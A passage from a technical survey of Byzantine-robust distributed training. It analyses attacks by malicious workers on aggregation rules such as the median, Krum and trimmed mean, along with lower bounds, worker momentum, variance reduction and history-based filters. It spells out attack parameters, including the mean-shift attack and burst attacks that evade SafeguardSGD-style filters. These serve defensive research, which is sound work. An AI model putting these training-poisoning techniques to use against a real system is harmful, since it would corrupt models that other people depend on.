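The attackers should choose a large ε against the coordinate-wise median, because their values have to lie beyond all the honest ones. Suppose three honest workers report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, although the honest average is 0.1. In general, when n = 2b + 1 and every attacker's value is lower than every honest one, the median is the smallest honest report. The smallest of h numbers with mean ḡⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ is at most ḡⱼ − σⱼ/√(h − 1). The median therefore has the wrong sign whenever 0 < ḡⱼ < σⱼ/√(h − 1). With 13 honest workers, the upper limit of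 that range is 0.29σⱼ.

Xie and colleagues state this as a theorem about expected values, using the variance of the noise distribution instead of the spread of the actual reports. That version is false for some noise distributions. If each of 13 honest workers reports 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, the true gradient is 1, well below the theorem's threshold of 2.9. But no honest report is negative, so twelve attackers cannot make the median negative. For normal noise, by contrast, the attack works on larger gradients than the theorem covers. The smallest of 13 reports is on average 1.67σⱼ below the true gradient, so the attackers can reverse the median's average direction even when the gradient is longer than the noise.

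Against Krum, the attackers need a *small* ε to keep their vector near the honest ones. Suppose six honest workers report 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Each attacker's four nearest neighbours are at distances 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.12, so its score is 0.1² + 0.12² = 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, so Krum outputs −0.1 even though the honest average is 0.22.

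Xie and colleagues also prove a general result for Krum with the most attackers it permits (n = 2b + 3). If the honest vectors are not too close to each other and lie within ‖ḡ_H‖ of their average, the attackers win once h > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2. For ε = 0.1, this condition requires at least 885 honest workers, though far fewer can be enough, as the toy example shows.

Their experiments used 25 workers, each averaging gradients over 50 CIFAR-10 images. The attack began after training had made some progress, and they repeated every run ten times.

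- With twelve attackers, the median failed for ε = 0.1 and ε = 10. Training stalled even when the attackers sent zeros (ε = 0), but withstood ε = −10, where they sent a long vector in the right direction.
- With eleven attackers, Krum failed for small ε and still failed at ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10.

The result at ε = 10 helps explain why Blanchard and colleagues found Krum robust, since they tested it against a reversed vector of large length. But attackers made up 48% and 44% of the workers in these runs, close to the maximum each rule allows, so the runs are little evidence of what a small minority can do.

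### Noise cancels while a constant shift adds up

Within a single round, a shift of 0.25σ is hard to distinguish from noise and does little damage. Its effect comes from repetition. Let ξ₁, …, ξ_t now be one honest worker's noise in rounds 1 to t. Because each has mean zero given the past, the products between different rounds vanish on average, and

E‖ξ₁ + … + ξ_t‖² ≤ tσ².

The sum therefore has a typical length of at most σ√t. A constant shift of length zσ adds up to zσt. With z = 0.25, the two compare as follows.

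| Rounds | Accumulated honest noise | Accumulated shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | 0.25σ |
| 16 | 4σ | 4σ |
| 100 | 10σ | 25σ |
| 1,000 | 32σ | 250σ |

The mean-shift attack keeps its direction almost automatically, because the attackers subtract the standard deviation σⱼ in every coordinate j, and σⱼ is always positive. The drift stops only where the gradient is large enough to cancel the shift. If the attack moves the median by 0.17σ, the squared gradient at that point is about 0.03σ².

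The same arithmetic could expose the attackers, because a server that added up each worker's deviations would see a clear difference between attackers and honest workers after a few hundred rounds. Worker momentum and filters such as the one in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) use this, but they only work if the server knows which worker sent which vector. A server that doesn't record the senders can't compute these sums, even if it keeps every vector.

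### A lower bound for methods that ignore the sender

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that such a server can't avoid an error floor. They call a method *permutation-invariant* if shuffling the vectors among the workers, differently in every round, doesn't change its output. Every memoryless rule that treats workers alike has this property. So does centred clipping when workers send plain gradients, because it stores its last output but not which worker sent which vector.

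The theorem applies when δn ≥ 4(1 + ln T). For every permutation-invariant method, there is then a quadratic problem with curvature μ on which the expected loss after T rounds exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times δσ²/μ. The proof extends the one-round argument about rare, large reports to a whole training run, with p = δ/6.

In Problem A, all n workers are honest, and the loss is f_A(x) = μx²/2 − σ√p·x. Each worker reports μx − σ/√p with probability p, and μx otherwise. The expected report is μx − σ√p, the true gradient, and the variance is σ²(1 − p). The minimum is at a = σ√p/μ.

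In *Problem B*, the loss is f_B(x) = μx²/2, with its minimum at 0, and δn of the workers are attackers. Honest workers always report the exact gradient μx. In every round, the attackers draw a random number C with the same distribution as the number of rare reports in Problem A. Then C of them send μx − σ/√p, and the rest send μx.

1. The attackers can carry this out as long as C ≤ δn. The mean of C is pn = δn/6, so they fail only if C exceeds six times its mean. By Chernoff's inequality, which bounds the chance that a sum of independent draws lands far above its mean, this has probability at most exp(−5δn/12). The condition on n makes that less than 1/(2T).
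2. Over all T rounds, the probability that the attackers ever fail is therefore at most 1/2.
3. If they never fail, the server receives the same vectors in both problems, apart from their order. A permutation-invariant method then returns the same point x̂ in both.
4. The excess losses are μ(x̂ − a)²/2 in Problem A and μx̂²/2 in Problem B. Their sum is smallest when x̂ lies halfway between the minima, where it equals μa²/4.
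5. Since this case has probability at least 1/2, the two expected excess losses add up to at least μa²/8. In at least one problem, the expected excess loss is therefore at least μa²/16 = δσ²/(96μ).

In the printed proof, the attackers in Problem B send μx − σ/√δ, which does not match the rare report in Problem A. To match it, they must use δ/6 in place of δ. The printed conclusion gives only the order of the error, δσ²/(6μ), and omits the factors from steps 4 and 5.

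If δ = 0.2, σ = μ = 1 and T = 1,000, then p = 1/30, the rare report is x − 5.48, and the minima are at 0.183 and 0. The condition requires n ≥ 4(1 + ln 1000)/0.2 = 158.2, or at least 159 workers. With 160 workers, exactly 32 are attackers. In an average round of Problem A, about five workers send the rare report, which 32 attackers can easily imitate. The printed expression gives an error of 0.033, while the full calculation guarantees an error of at least 0.0021. On a quadratic, the squared gradient is 2μ times the excess loss, so it is guaranteed to be at least 0.0042.

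The requirement on n is far stricter than necessary because it comes from a convenient inequality. With 25 workers and five attackers, the exact probability that more than five workers draw the rare report in at least one of 1,000 rounds is at most 14%, so the proof still works. The factor of six in p is also a safety margin. With very many workers, p can be close to δ, which raises the guaranteed excess loss to almost δσ²/(8μ), or 0.025 in the example.

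Longer training and smaller steps can't help, because the proof makes no assumption about how the method uses the vectors. For a longer run, the proof only requires slightly more workers (297 for a million rounds). As the curvature μ shrinks, the guaranteed excess loss grows without limit, while the lower bound on the squared gradient stays at δσ²/48. Both losses are convex, but the bound also applies to guarantees for non-convex losses, since those must hold for every L-smooth function.

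The attackers in Problem B can be the same workers in every round, so a method that tracks senders could identify them, because only they ever send the rare report. Tracking no longer helps if the attackers can change each round, and Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the bound then holds for *every* algorithm. They suggest registering participants in advance so that attackers can't return under new names.

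### The floor for a given κ

This lower bound depends on the fraction of attackers but not on how good the aggregation rule is. Ruan and colleagues express the floor through κ instead, and also let the honest workers' true gradients differ. Suppose these differ from their average ∇f by at most B²‖∇f‖² in mean square, so that they all agree at a stationary point. (A disagreement that remains there creates a separate floor.) For robust SGD without momentum, the floor follows in three steps:

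1. The honest vectors have an expected spread of at most σ² + B²‖∇f‖².
2. A κ-robust rule therefore deviates from the honest average by at most κσ² + κB²‖∇f‖² in mean square.
3. This is an absolute error of κσ² and a relative error of κB². By the earlier bound for inexact gradients, the floor for small steps and κB² < 1 is

κσ²/(1 − κB²).

With 25 workers and five attackers, κ is at least 1/3. At κ = 1/3, the floor is 0.33σ² for B² = 0, 0.5σ² for B² = 1 and σ² for B² = 2, and the guarantee disappears at B² = 3. Larger steps raise the floor slightly. With B² = 1 and a step of 0.01/L, the exact theorem gives 0.55σ² instead of 0.5σ². In the corresponding bound for worker momentum, the part of the floor that comes from σ² vanishes.

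To show that the bound is tight, Ruan and colleagues constructed a problem with two honest workers and no attackers. The workers' losses are (1 + B)μx²/2 and (1 − B)μx²/2, and each adds noise of +σ or −σ with equal probability. The aggregation rule computes the average of the two reports and then misses it by √κ times their standard deviation, which is exactly as much as κ-robustness allows. It chooses the sign so that the errors do not cancel over time. On average, the server then follows the gradient of a different quadratic, and the model settles near that quadratic's minimum. The squared gradient of the true loss there is

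κσ²/(4(1 − √κB/2)²).

This expression matches the upper bound up to a constant factor when κB² is well below 1. But as κB² approaches 1, the upper bound grows without limit while the expression approaches κσ².

More workers close the gap. Suppose a very large group is split evenly between the two losses, and the rule always subtracts √κ times the standard deviation of the reports. That standard deviation is then almost constant, at √(σ² + B²‖∇f‖²). The model stops where the gradient equals the rule's error, so ‖∇f‖² = κ(σ² + B²‖∇f‖²). Solving for the squared gradient gives exactly κσ²/(1 − κB²).

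The construction depends on a worst-case κ-robust rule that no one would use in practice. Ruan and colleagues infer that κ, and not just the fraction of attackers, sets the fundamental limit when κ is much larger than b/n. This inference holds for proofs that use only κ, but it does not establish that Krum, a median or a trimmed mean has a floor of this size.

With 25 workers, five attackers, normal noise and equal data, no attack can shift the trimmed mean by more than 0.40σⱼ on average in any coordinate j. On a quadratic loss, a constant shift of that size produces a floor of about 0.16σ². The general bound gives a floor about twice as high, 0.33σ², even for the smallest possible κ.

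## Independence across rounds and worker momentum

Over many rounds, honest noise mostly cancels, while a constant shift from attackers adds up. With worker momentum, each worker averages its own gradients over time before the server combines them. This removes most of the honest noise, so the honest workers' averages differ much less and attacks are harder to disguise. El Mhamdi and colleagues had seen the benefit in experiments before Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the method removes the error floor on non-convex losses.

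### Averaging over time

In every round, honest worker i computes a stochastic gradient gᵢ, updates a stored vector

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ

and sends mᵢ to the server, which applies a robust rule to the n vectors it receives. The number β lies between 0 and 1, and the first mᵢ is simply the first gradient. Write w = 1 − β for the weight of the newest gradient. A gradient that is k rounds old has weight w(1 − w)ᵏ, so the average reaches back about 1/w rounds.

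Suppose for now that the model stands still. The noise in mᵢ is then a weighted sum of the noise from many rounds. As before, the products between different rounds vanish on average if each round's noise has mean zero given the past, and the squares add up to

σ²w²(1 + (1 − w)² + (1 − w)⁴ + …) = σ²w/(2 − w).

The variance falls 19-fold with β = 0.9 and 199-fold with β = 0.99. The proof uses independence across rounds in this step. In ordinary SGD, independence only keeps the noise from biasing the update, but here it also brings the honest vectors closer together. If a worker processed the same sample in every round, its noise would never change and momentum would not reduce it.

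The error bound of a κ-robust rule falls by the same factor. When β = 0.9, attackers who want to stay within 0.25 standard deviations of the honest average can shift their vectors by only 0.057σ, and the median's floor under the mean-shift attack falls from about 0.03σ² to 0.0015σ². Averaging also makes skewed noise more symmetric, as larger batches do. For exponential noise with standard deviation 1, the median's bias without attackers falls from 0.31 to about 0.02.

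The workers have to average their own gradients over time. If the server averages its outputs instead, a median that is off by 0.17σ in the same direction every round stays off by 0.17σ. Server momentum also does not use information about which worker sent which vector, so the lower bound for permutation-invariant methods applies to it. That bound does not cover worker momentum as long as the attackers cannot change identity from round to round, because each vector then depends on one worker's past gradients.

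Larger batches also reduce the variance, but they require more computation. In the earlier example with 16 workers, lowering the floor from 0.3 to 0.007 took 43 samples per gradient. Momentum with β ≈ 0.955 reduces the variance by the same factor, and each worker draws only one new sample per round and stores one extra vector.

### Old gradients are slightly wrong

The model moves every round, so the older gradients in the average were computed at earlier points. Suppose every update vector has length r. Then k rounds ago the model was at most kγr away, and by L-smoothness the gradient there differed from the current one by at most Lkγr. The average age of the gradients is just under 1/w rounds, so the bias of mᵢ is at most about Lγr/w.

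Karimireddy and colleagues set w = 8Lγ, which keeps this bias below r/8. Such a bias shrinks with the gradient, so it only slows training. However, a longer memory then requires a shorter step.

### The proof

Let m̄ₜ be the average of the honest workers' momenta in round t, mₜ the server's output, and eₜ = m̄ₜ − ∇f(xₜ) the error of that average.

1. Unrolling the update shows that two honest momenta differ by at most 2σ²(w + (1 − w)^(t−1)) in mean square. The second term is left over from the first round, when each momentum was a single gradient. A (δ_max, c)-robust rule therefore misses m̄ₜ by at most cδ times this amount.
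2. The error obeys

   eₜ = (1 − w)(eₜ₋₁ + ∇f(xₜ₋₁) − ∇f(xₜ)) + w(ḡₜ − ∇f(xₜ)),

   where ḡₜ is the average of the new honest gradients. The first part is the old error plus the effect of the model's movement, and the last part is new noise.
3. The new noise has mean zero given the past, so it adds to the squared error without a cross product. Smoothness bounds the effect of the movement. For w ≥ 8Lγ, this gives

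   E‖eₜ‖² ≤ (1 − 2w/5) E‖eₜ₋₁‖² + (w/10) E‖∇f(xₜ₋₁)‖² + (w/10) E‖mₜ₋₁ − m̄ₜ₋₁‖² + 2w²σ²/n.

4. The inequality for arbitrary update vectors gives

   f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − (γ/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + γ‖eₜ‖² + γ‖mₜ − m̄ₜ‖².

5. Multiply the recursion in step 3 by 5γ/(2w), add it to step 4 and sum over the rounds. The gradient term from the recursion uses up half of the progress, and the rest remains.

The recursion loses a fraction 2w/5 of the old error in each round and gains noise of order w². By itself, the noise therefore settles at about 5wσ²/n, which is proportional to w and hence to the step size. With w = 8Lγ, the sum becomes

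(1/T) Σ E‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 4Δ/(γT) + 80Lγσ²(2/n + cδ),

plus start-up terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/(γT). The noise caused by attackers now has a factor γ, so smaller steps reduce it. With the best step size, the theorem reads

(1/T) Σ E‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 16√(σ²(1/n + cδ)(10LΔ + 3cδσ²)/T) + 32LΔ/T + 20σ²(1/n + cδ)/T.

For long runs and constant c, this is of order √(σ²(1/n + δ)/T). Both γ and w shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so momentum averages over more rounds in longer runs. If β is fixed instead, momentum lowers the error floor but does not remove it.

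### What attackers cost with 25 workers

With 25 workers and no attackers, 1/n + δ is 0.04. If five of the workers are attackers, δ is 0.2 and the sum is 0.24. The bound is then about 2.4 times as high after the same number of rounds, and reaching the same target takes six times as many rounds. This is about the bound that four honest workers would give. Adding workers helps little if the fraction of attackers stays the same, since the sum is still 0.204 with 250 workers.

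With L = Δ = σ² = c = 1 and no attackers, the theorem gives w = 0.063 for a run of 10,000 rounds, a memory of about 16 gradients. With 20% attackers, the memory grows to 29 gradients and the step size shrinks by almost half. A run of a million rounds needs ten times the memory in both cases. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the usual settings can stay unchanged if δ is no larger than about 1/n.

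Standard software often uses the update m ← βm + g, which is the same method with steps 1/(1 − β) times longer. Raising β in this version without changing the learning rate therefore lengthens the steps, whereas the theorem's steps get shorter as β rises.

The comparison is much less favourable when c has a realistic value. With centred clipping's c of 4,000, δ = 0.1, 25 workers, 10,000 rounds and the other constants equal to 1, the theorem bounds the average squared gradient by about 112, although the squared gradient at the start is at most 2. For the trimmed mean with five attackers among 25 workers, the bound of Allouah and colleagues gives κ ≤ 2.7, which corresponds to cδ = 1.3. The sum 1/n + cδ is then 1.37, compared with 1 for a single trusted machine. The theorem therefore proves that training converges, but with the known constants it does not prove that the 25 workers do better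 than one trusted machine. A sharper analysis could change this, because the smallest possible κ, 1/3, would reduce the sum to 0.21.

The start-up term 3cδσ² also affects the best batch size. For a fixed number of samples per worker, doubling the batch size and halving the number of rounds leaves σ²/T unchanged, halves the start-up term and doubles 32LΔ/T. The best batch size therefore grows with the fraction of attackers. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) studies this choice.

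### Momentum with other aggregation rules

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved convergence whenever fewer than half the workers are attackers, using rules that don't need to know σ. They call a rule a *resilient averaging* if its output is within λ times the largest distance between two honest vectors of the honest average. Every rule has a λ of at least b/(n − b). With 25 workers and five attackers, that minimum is 0.25. Averaging the group of n − b vectors with the smallest diameter achieves λ = 0.5, but finding that group requires the slow search that Krum avoids. The known λ for the trimmed mean is up to 2.2.

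Their proof uses the same observation, that honest workers' momenta move closer together as training proceeds. They tested the method on three image data sets against four attacks. Momentum and resilient averaging worked best together, and each alone did poorly against some attacks.

When the workers' data are alike and β = 1 − 32Lγ, Ruan and colleagues obtain a bound of order Δ/(γT) + γ(1 + κ)σ². This bound has no error floor, but its noise term does not shrink as workers are added, even when κ = 0. Their bound for robust SGD without momentum contains a term σ²/h, so the momentum analysis loses some of the benefit of having many workers.

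Recent work combines robust momentum with other kinds of server update. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) proves convergence for Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the momentum before each step. Two earlier papers it cites analyse a server that normalises the length of the combined momentum.

### Correcting the old gradients

Momentum-based variance reduction removes the bias of old gradients instead of merely limiting it. The worker evaluates each new sample at both the current and the previous model and uses the difference to bring its stored average up to date:

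mᵢ ← w gᵢ(xₜ) + (1 − w)(mᵢ + gᵢ(xₜ) − gᵢ(xₜ₋₁)).

In the error recursion, noise with mean zero replaces the effect of the model's movement. The squares of this noise add up without cross products, so w only has to be of order L²γ² instead of Lγ. The honest variance then falls in proportion to γ², and with γ of order T^(−1/3), the average squared gradient norm falls as T^(−2/3). Reducing it 100-fold takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times for ordinary momentum. Karimireddy and colleagues proved this rate under attack, and without attackers it matches the lower bound of Arjevani and colleagues. To simplify the proof, they let the first round use a batch of T samples, which roughly doubles the total number of samples.

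The method needs the mean-square smoothness that faster scaling required without attackers,

E‖gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)‖² ≤ L²‖x − y‖².

This can fail even when f itself is smooth. Let the loss of a sample a be |x − a|, where a is drawn uniformly from [−1, 1]. On this interval the average loss is a parabola with L = 1. But each sample's gradient jumps from −1 to +1 at x = a, so the expected squared difference between a sample's gradients at x and y is 2|x − y|. When x and y are close, this exceeds L²|x − y|² for any fixed L. Networks with ReLU activations have similar jumps in their gradients.

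### Variance reduction on a finite data set

A finite data set allows faster rates and makes the variance bound unnecessary. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, proposed Byz-VR-MARINA for this case. Each honest worker holds N samples. In every round, all workers do one of two things:

- With a small probability p, each worker computes its full gradient.
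- Otherwise, each worker draws a batch of s samples, estimates how much the gradient changed since the last step, and adds this change to the server's previous output.

The worker may also compress the change before sending it. In either case, the server applies a robust rule to the results.

The noise condition limits only the variance of the estimated change in the gradient between two points x and y, which may be at most 𝓛²‖x − y‖²/s for some constant 𝓛. In the earlier example, where the stochastic gradient is 0 or 2x, no σ² bounds the gradient's variance everywhere, but the change between x and y has variance (x − y)², so the new condition holds with 𝓛 = 1 and batches of one.

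Honest workers with the same data all start from the server's previous vector, so their messages differ only by the noise in their estimates of how the gradient changed. This noise is small when the model has hardly moved, so the robust rule's error is at most proportional to ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖². The derivation for arbitrary update vectors discarded a negative term, −(γ/2)(1 − Lγ)‖mₜ‖², which is also proportional to ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖². For small enough steps, this term offsets the error. In full-gradient rounds, these workers send identical vectors, so the robust rule returns the exact gradient and removes any accumulated error.

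For identical data, the resulting theorem has no floor and a rate of 1/T:

E‖∇f(x̂)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(γT),

where x̂ is a random iterate. Attackers still make the method slower, because the allowed step depends on cδ. Leaving out constants and choosing the best batch size, the number of samples each worker processes for a given accuracy is proportional to √(N/n) without attackers and to (cδ)^(1/3)N^(2/3) with them. With a million samples per worker, 25 workers and cδ = 0.2, these factors are 200 and about 5,800. If every round used full gradients, the factor would be a million.

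Not every variance-reduction method combines well with a robust rule. Gorbunov and colleagues point out that Byrd-SAGA, an earlier combination with the geometric median, has a far worse convergence rate than the same method on a single machine, because its analysis depends on unbiased updates and the median is biased. *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient* (2023) has the same difficulty. Under bounded variance, its bound has an error floor proportional to δσ²/s, which the paper describes as unavoidable for that method in the worst case.

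The experiments of Gorbunov and colleagues used four honest workers and one attacker, all with access to a9a, a standard data set for binary classification. Byz-VR-MARINA was the only method that converged at a steady exponential rate under every attack. The model was regularised logistic regression, which is strongly convex, so these runs do not test the non-convex theorem. For a language model that sees each token about once, one full gradient would take as much computation as the entire training run.

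### Double momentum

Byz-DM21, the method in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum and Variance Reduction* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026), avoids full gradients. Each worker applies momentum twice, so the second running average smooths the first. The worker then sends a compressed update, such as the differences in the 10% of coordinates where its new average differs most from the server's copy.

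Li and colleagues proved that, for small w, the second average has about half the variance of the first. Averaging twice also doubles the average age of the gradients, which they do not mention when stating the result. With β = 0.9, double momentum reduces the variance 38-fold, with an average age of 18 rounds, while single momentum with β = 0.95 reduces it 39-fold, with an average age of 19. The two are nearly equivalent when workers send full vectors, so any advantage of double momentum must come from its interaction with compression. The theorem supports this, because its compression errors involve higher powers of w than those of the earlier single-momentum method.

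Byz-DM21 needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds to reach a gradient of length ε. A variant that also corrects the old gradients reduces this to 1/ε³, but requires every sample's gradient to be Lipschitz. When the workers' data differ, both guarantees leave some error that more rounds do not remove. Li and colleagues also say that Byz-DM21 speeds up with more workers when nobody attacks. Their theorem does not show this, because even at κ = 0 its bound contains a term, 28wσ², that does not depend on the number of workers.

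Another experiment used the a9a dataset, with eight attackers among 20 workers. Both new methods converged quickly under four attacks, while Byz-VR-MARINA fluctuated strongly. However, the new methods sent the largest coordinates and Byz-VR-MARINA sent random ones, as its theory requires, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of double momentum.

### Momentum in image experiments

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 32. They compared five aggregation rules with and without momentum. The attackers used the mean-shift attack, the reversal attack of Xie and colleagues, gradients with flipped signs, or wrong labels. Momentum generally improved every rule, and more momentum made training more stable. Centred clipping did best in almost every case, and under the two hidden attacks, mean-shift and reversal,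 it performed almost as well as training without attackers.

The number of attackers in these runs is unclear. The main text gives eleven for the reversal attack and five for the others, but the appendix gives eleven for all of them. The appendix also reports a shift of z ≈ 1.06, which fits eleven attackers but not five. If the appendix is right, momentum withstood more than twice as many attackers in the other attacks as the main text reports, although eleven is well above the 10% of attackers for which centred clipping has a guarantee.

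Ruan and colleagues separated the effect of sampling noise from that of differences in the data. They extended the MNIST runs described earlier by varying the batch size, how unevenly they divided the digits among the 17 workers, and whether four workers attacked. The baseline averaged only the honest workers' vectors.

| Workers' data | Samples per gradient | Attackers | Without momentum | With momentum |
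|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 1 | 0 | Far worse than the baseline | Close to the baseline |
| Very different | 64 | 0 | Worse than the baseline | Almost the same as without |
| Very different | 1 | 0 or 4 | Worse than the baseline | Better, but still worse than the baseline |

Momentum helped when sampling noise was the main problem. It made almost no difference when the main problem was differences between the workers' data, because those differences persist from round to round and averaging over time cannot remove them. Runs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, using four samples per gradient and moderately different data across workers, showed the same pattern as the last row.

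The workers' data differed in every run with attackers, so the experiments don't test the case where the theory is most favorable, which combines attackers, noisy gradients and similar data. The 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10 are better evidence for that case.

### When samples depend on earlier ones

In practice, successive samples are rarely independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) notes that deep learning mostly uses random reshuffling, which means shuffling the data, going through every sample once, and shuffling again. Experiments that measure training in passes over the data, as the 2021 CIFAR-10 runs do, normally use reshuffling. If those runs did, the independence assumption fails in the experiments that support the method.

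Without attackers, reshuffling can reduce error faster than independent sampling. For smooth, strongly convex losses and a large number of passes K over the data, the error falls in proportion to 1/K² instead of 1/K, according to *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025).

There appears to be no published convergence theorem for reshuffled SGD with attackers. Part of the momentum proof would still hold. At a fixed model, the noise in two different samples from the same pass is slightly negatively correlated, so averaging them reduces the variance a little more than averaging independent samples, and honest momenta would still move closer together. But the proof also needs each round's noise to have mean zero given the past, which reshuffling violates. The cross product in step 3 then no longer vanishes, and the model's parameters depend on the same samples. The success of momentum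 in experiments suggests that the effect is small, but nobody seems to have bounded it under attack.

Dependence is more harmful when successive samples resemble each other, as when a robot records its surroundings or a user's data arrive in order. The usual model is a Markov chain, in which the next sample depends on the past only through the current one. Suppose the noise in one round has correlation 0.9 with the noise in the next round, 0.81 with the round after, and so on. Momentum with β = 0.9 then only halves the variance, compared with a 19-fold reduction for independent noise. With β = 0.99, the reduction is 11-fold instead of 199-fold. When momentum has a long memory, the variance is about 19 times what it would be with independent noise. The floor could still vanish as the memory grows, but the server would need about 19 times as many rounds.

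Theorems for Markovian data without attackers use the fact that samples far enough apart are almost independent. *Adapting to Mixing Time in Stochastic Optimization with Markovian Data* (2022) delays the samples by K steps and compares them with a chain already in its long-run distribution. *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* (2026) studies many honest machines, each following its own chain.

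The nearest result that allows for attackers is for a different algorithm, federated Q-learning, in which several agents jointly learn the value of each action in each state. In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026), each honest agent keeps only one in τ of its observations, with τ large enough that those kept are almost independent, so the proof for independent samples carries over. The same thinning should work for worker momentum on a non-convex loss, because it changes only which samples the honest workers use. These workers would have to know roughly how fast their data mix and discard all but one in τ samples. No published theorem appears to cover this case.

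## Filtering workers by their history

Worker momentum makes attacks harder to hide, but it doesn't identify the attackers. The server can do that by keeping a running sum of each worker's gradients and expelling workers whose sums drift away from the rest. A constant shift outgrows the accumulated honest noise, so a persistent attacker eventually stands out. In theory, attackers then add fewer extra rounds than they do with momentum. But the proof requires a bound V on every draw of the noise, ‖ξ‖ ≤ V, not just a bound on its variance. V is at least the noise's standard deviation and can be far larger.

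### From convex to non-convex losses

*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) introduced the idea for convex losses. The server tracks the sum of each worker's gradients gᵢ and the sum of their inner products ⟨gᵢ, xₜ − x₁⟩ with the model's displacement from its starting point. The convex proof measures a worker's harm by adding up ⟨gᵢ − ∇f(xₜ), xₜ − x*⟩, where x* is the minimum. Writing xₜ − x* as (xₜ − x₁) + (x₁ − x*) splits this harm into one part that shows up in the inner products and another that shows up in the gradient sum, so a worker that passes checks on both sums can't have done much damage. A further check rejects any single gradient that lies more than 4V from a central one.

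For non-convex losses, the harm depends on ⟨∇f(xₜ), gᵢ − ∇f(xₜ)⟩, which the server can't compute because it doesn't know ∇f(xₜ). Allen-Zhu, Ebrahimian and colleagues found a way around this in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Their algorithm, SafeguardSGD, uses only sums of gradients, but over limited windows. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds each trusted worker's new gradient to two running sums for that worker. One restarts every T₀ rounds and the other every T₁ rounds, with T₀ < T₁.
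2. For each window, it picks a reference, which can be any trusted worker whose sum lies within a distance R of the sums of more than half of all workers. R grows with the square root of the window's length.
3. It permanently expels every worker whose sum lies more than 2R from the reference in either window.
4. It moves the model along the average of this round's gradients from the workers it trusted when the round began.

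(The original also divides each gradient by the number of trusted workers before adding it.)

The windows fix a weakness in the convex algorithm, which sums over the whole run. Allen-Zhu and colleagues exploited it on a neural network with four attackers among ten workers. The attackers sent honest gradients most of the time, then concentrated the deviation allowed for the whole run into five consecutive passes over the data by multiplying their gradients by −5. The average of all ten workers is then (6 − 20)/10 = −1.4 times the gradient, so the model moves uphill. When the attack began within the first 75 passes, the network's weights diverged in a single pass, and no worker met the filter's criterion for expulsion.

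### Why honest workers stay

Let S be the sum of the true gradients over a window of T rounds. The proof compares distances from S to show that the server keeps every honest worker.

1. An honest worker's sum differs from S only by its accumulated noise. By an inequality of Pinelis, if T noise vectors have length at most V and mean zero given the past, their sum is longer than V√(2T ln(2/p)) with probability at most p. Allowing for n workers and T rounds, all honest sums stay within r = V√(2T ln(2nT/p)) of S, except with probability p.
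2. Any two honest sums are therefore at most 2r apart. If the server sets R = 2r, every honest worker qualifies as the reference, so a reference always exists.
3. The reference may be an attacker. But it lies within 2r of more than half the workers, at least one of whom is honest, so it lies within 3r of S.
4. Every honest sum is then within 4r = 2R of the reference, and the server expels no honest worker.
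5. An attacker whom the server keeps is within 4r of the reference, and so within 7r of S.

These thresholds are loose. With 25 workers, a window of 1,000 rounds and p = 1%, r is about 176V, and the server expels a worker only at 4r, or 702V. A shift of 0.25V per round adds up to only 250V over that window, so the server doesn't detect it. Detecting it would take a window of about 9,000 rounds.

Step 1 fails if the noise has only bounded variance. Chebyshev's inequality must then replace Pinelis's, and r becomes σ√(nT/p), which is 50σ√T in the example instead of 5.6V√T. A server that kept the narrow threshold, with σ in place of V, would expel honest workers. For example, suppose the noise is zero except for a one-in-a-million chance of having length 1,000σ. A single such draw exceeds 702σ, and over a million rounds 63% of the honest workers would have at least one.

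The bound doesn't have to be absolute. Sub-Gaussian noise almost never exceeds V by more than a factor of order √log(nT), so Alistarh and colleagues call the difference negligible. Khanduri, Bulusu and colleagues (2019), in *Byzantine Resilient Non-Convex SVRG with Distributed Batch Gradient Computations*, filter batch gradients within a single round and also need the bound. They note that a bound on the average would be enough if there were no attackers. They label the condition ‖ξ‖ ≤ V "Bounded Variance", so a reader who compares theorems by the names of their assumptions would miss that it is stronger than a bound on the variance.

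### From limited drift to a convergence rate

Over one window, the remaining attackers can shift the sum of the server's updates by at most about 7δr. When the honest workers' average noise is included, the squared length of the total deviation is at most of order TV²(δ² + 1/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Suppose the gradient hardly changes during the window. Then T steps lower the loss by about γT‖∇f‖², while the deviation raises it by at most γ‖∇f‖ times its own length. Progress wins as long as

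‖∇f‖² > V²(δ² + 1/n)/T,

up to constants. Longer windows lower this floor, but after about 1/(Lγ) rounds the gradient may have changed completely. With a window of that length, the floor is LγV²(δ² + 1/n). It has a factor γ, so smaller steps reduce it.

The full proof also has to handle changes in the gradient within a window. For this it assumes that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, changes at a limited rate, which the momentum theorem does not require. The change in the gradient is then roughly the Hessian times the model's movement, and the movement includes the sum of all earlier deviations. This leads to products between each round's deviation Dₜ and the earlier ones. Their sum is under control too, because

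2 Σ ⟨Dₖ, Dₜ⟩ = ‖Σ Dₜ‖² − Σ ‖Dₜ‖²,

where the sum on the left runs over all pairs with k < t, and the filter limits both terms on the right.

Balancing the floor against the starting gap, as in ordinary SGD, gives the guarantee. With high probability, SafeguardSGD reaches a gradient of length ε after a number of rounds of order

LΔV²(δ² + 1/n)/ε⁴,

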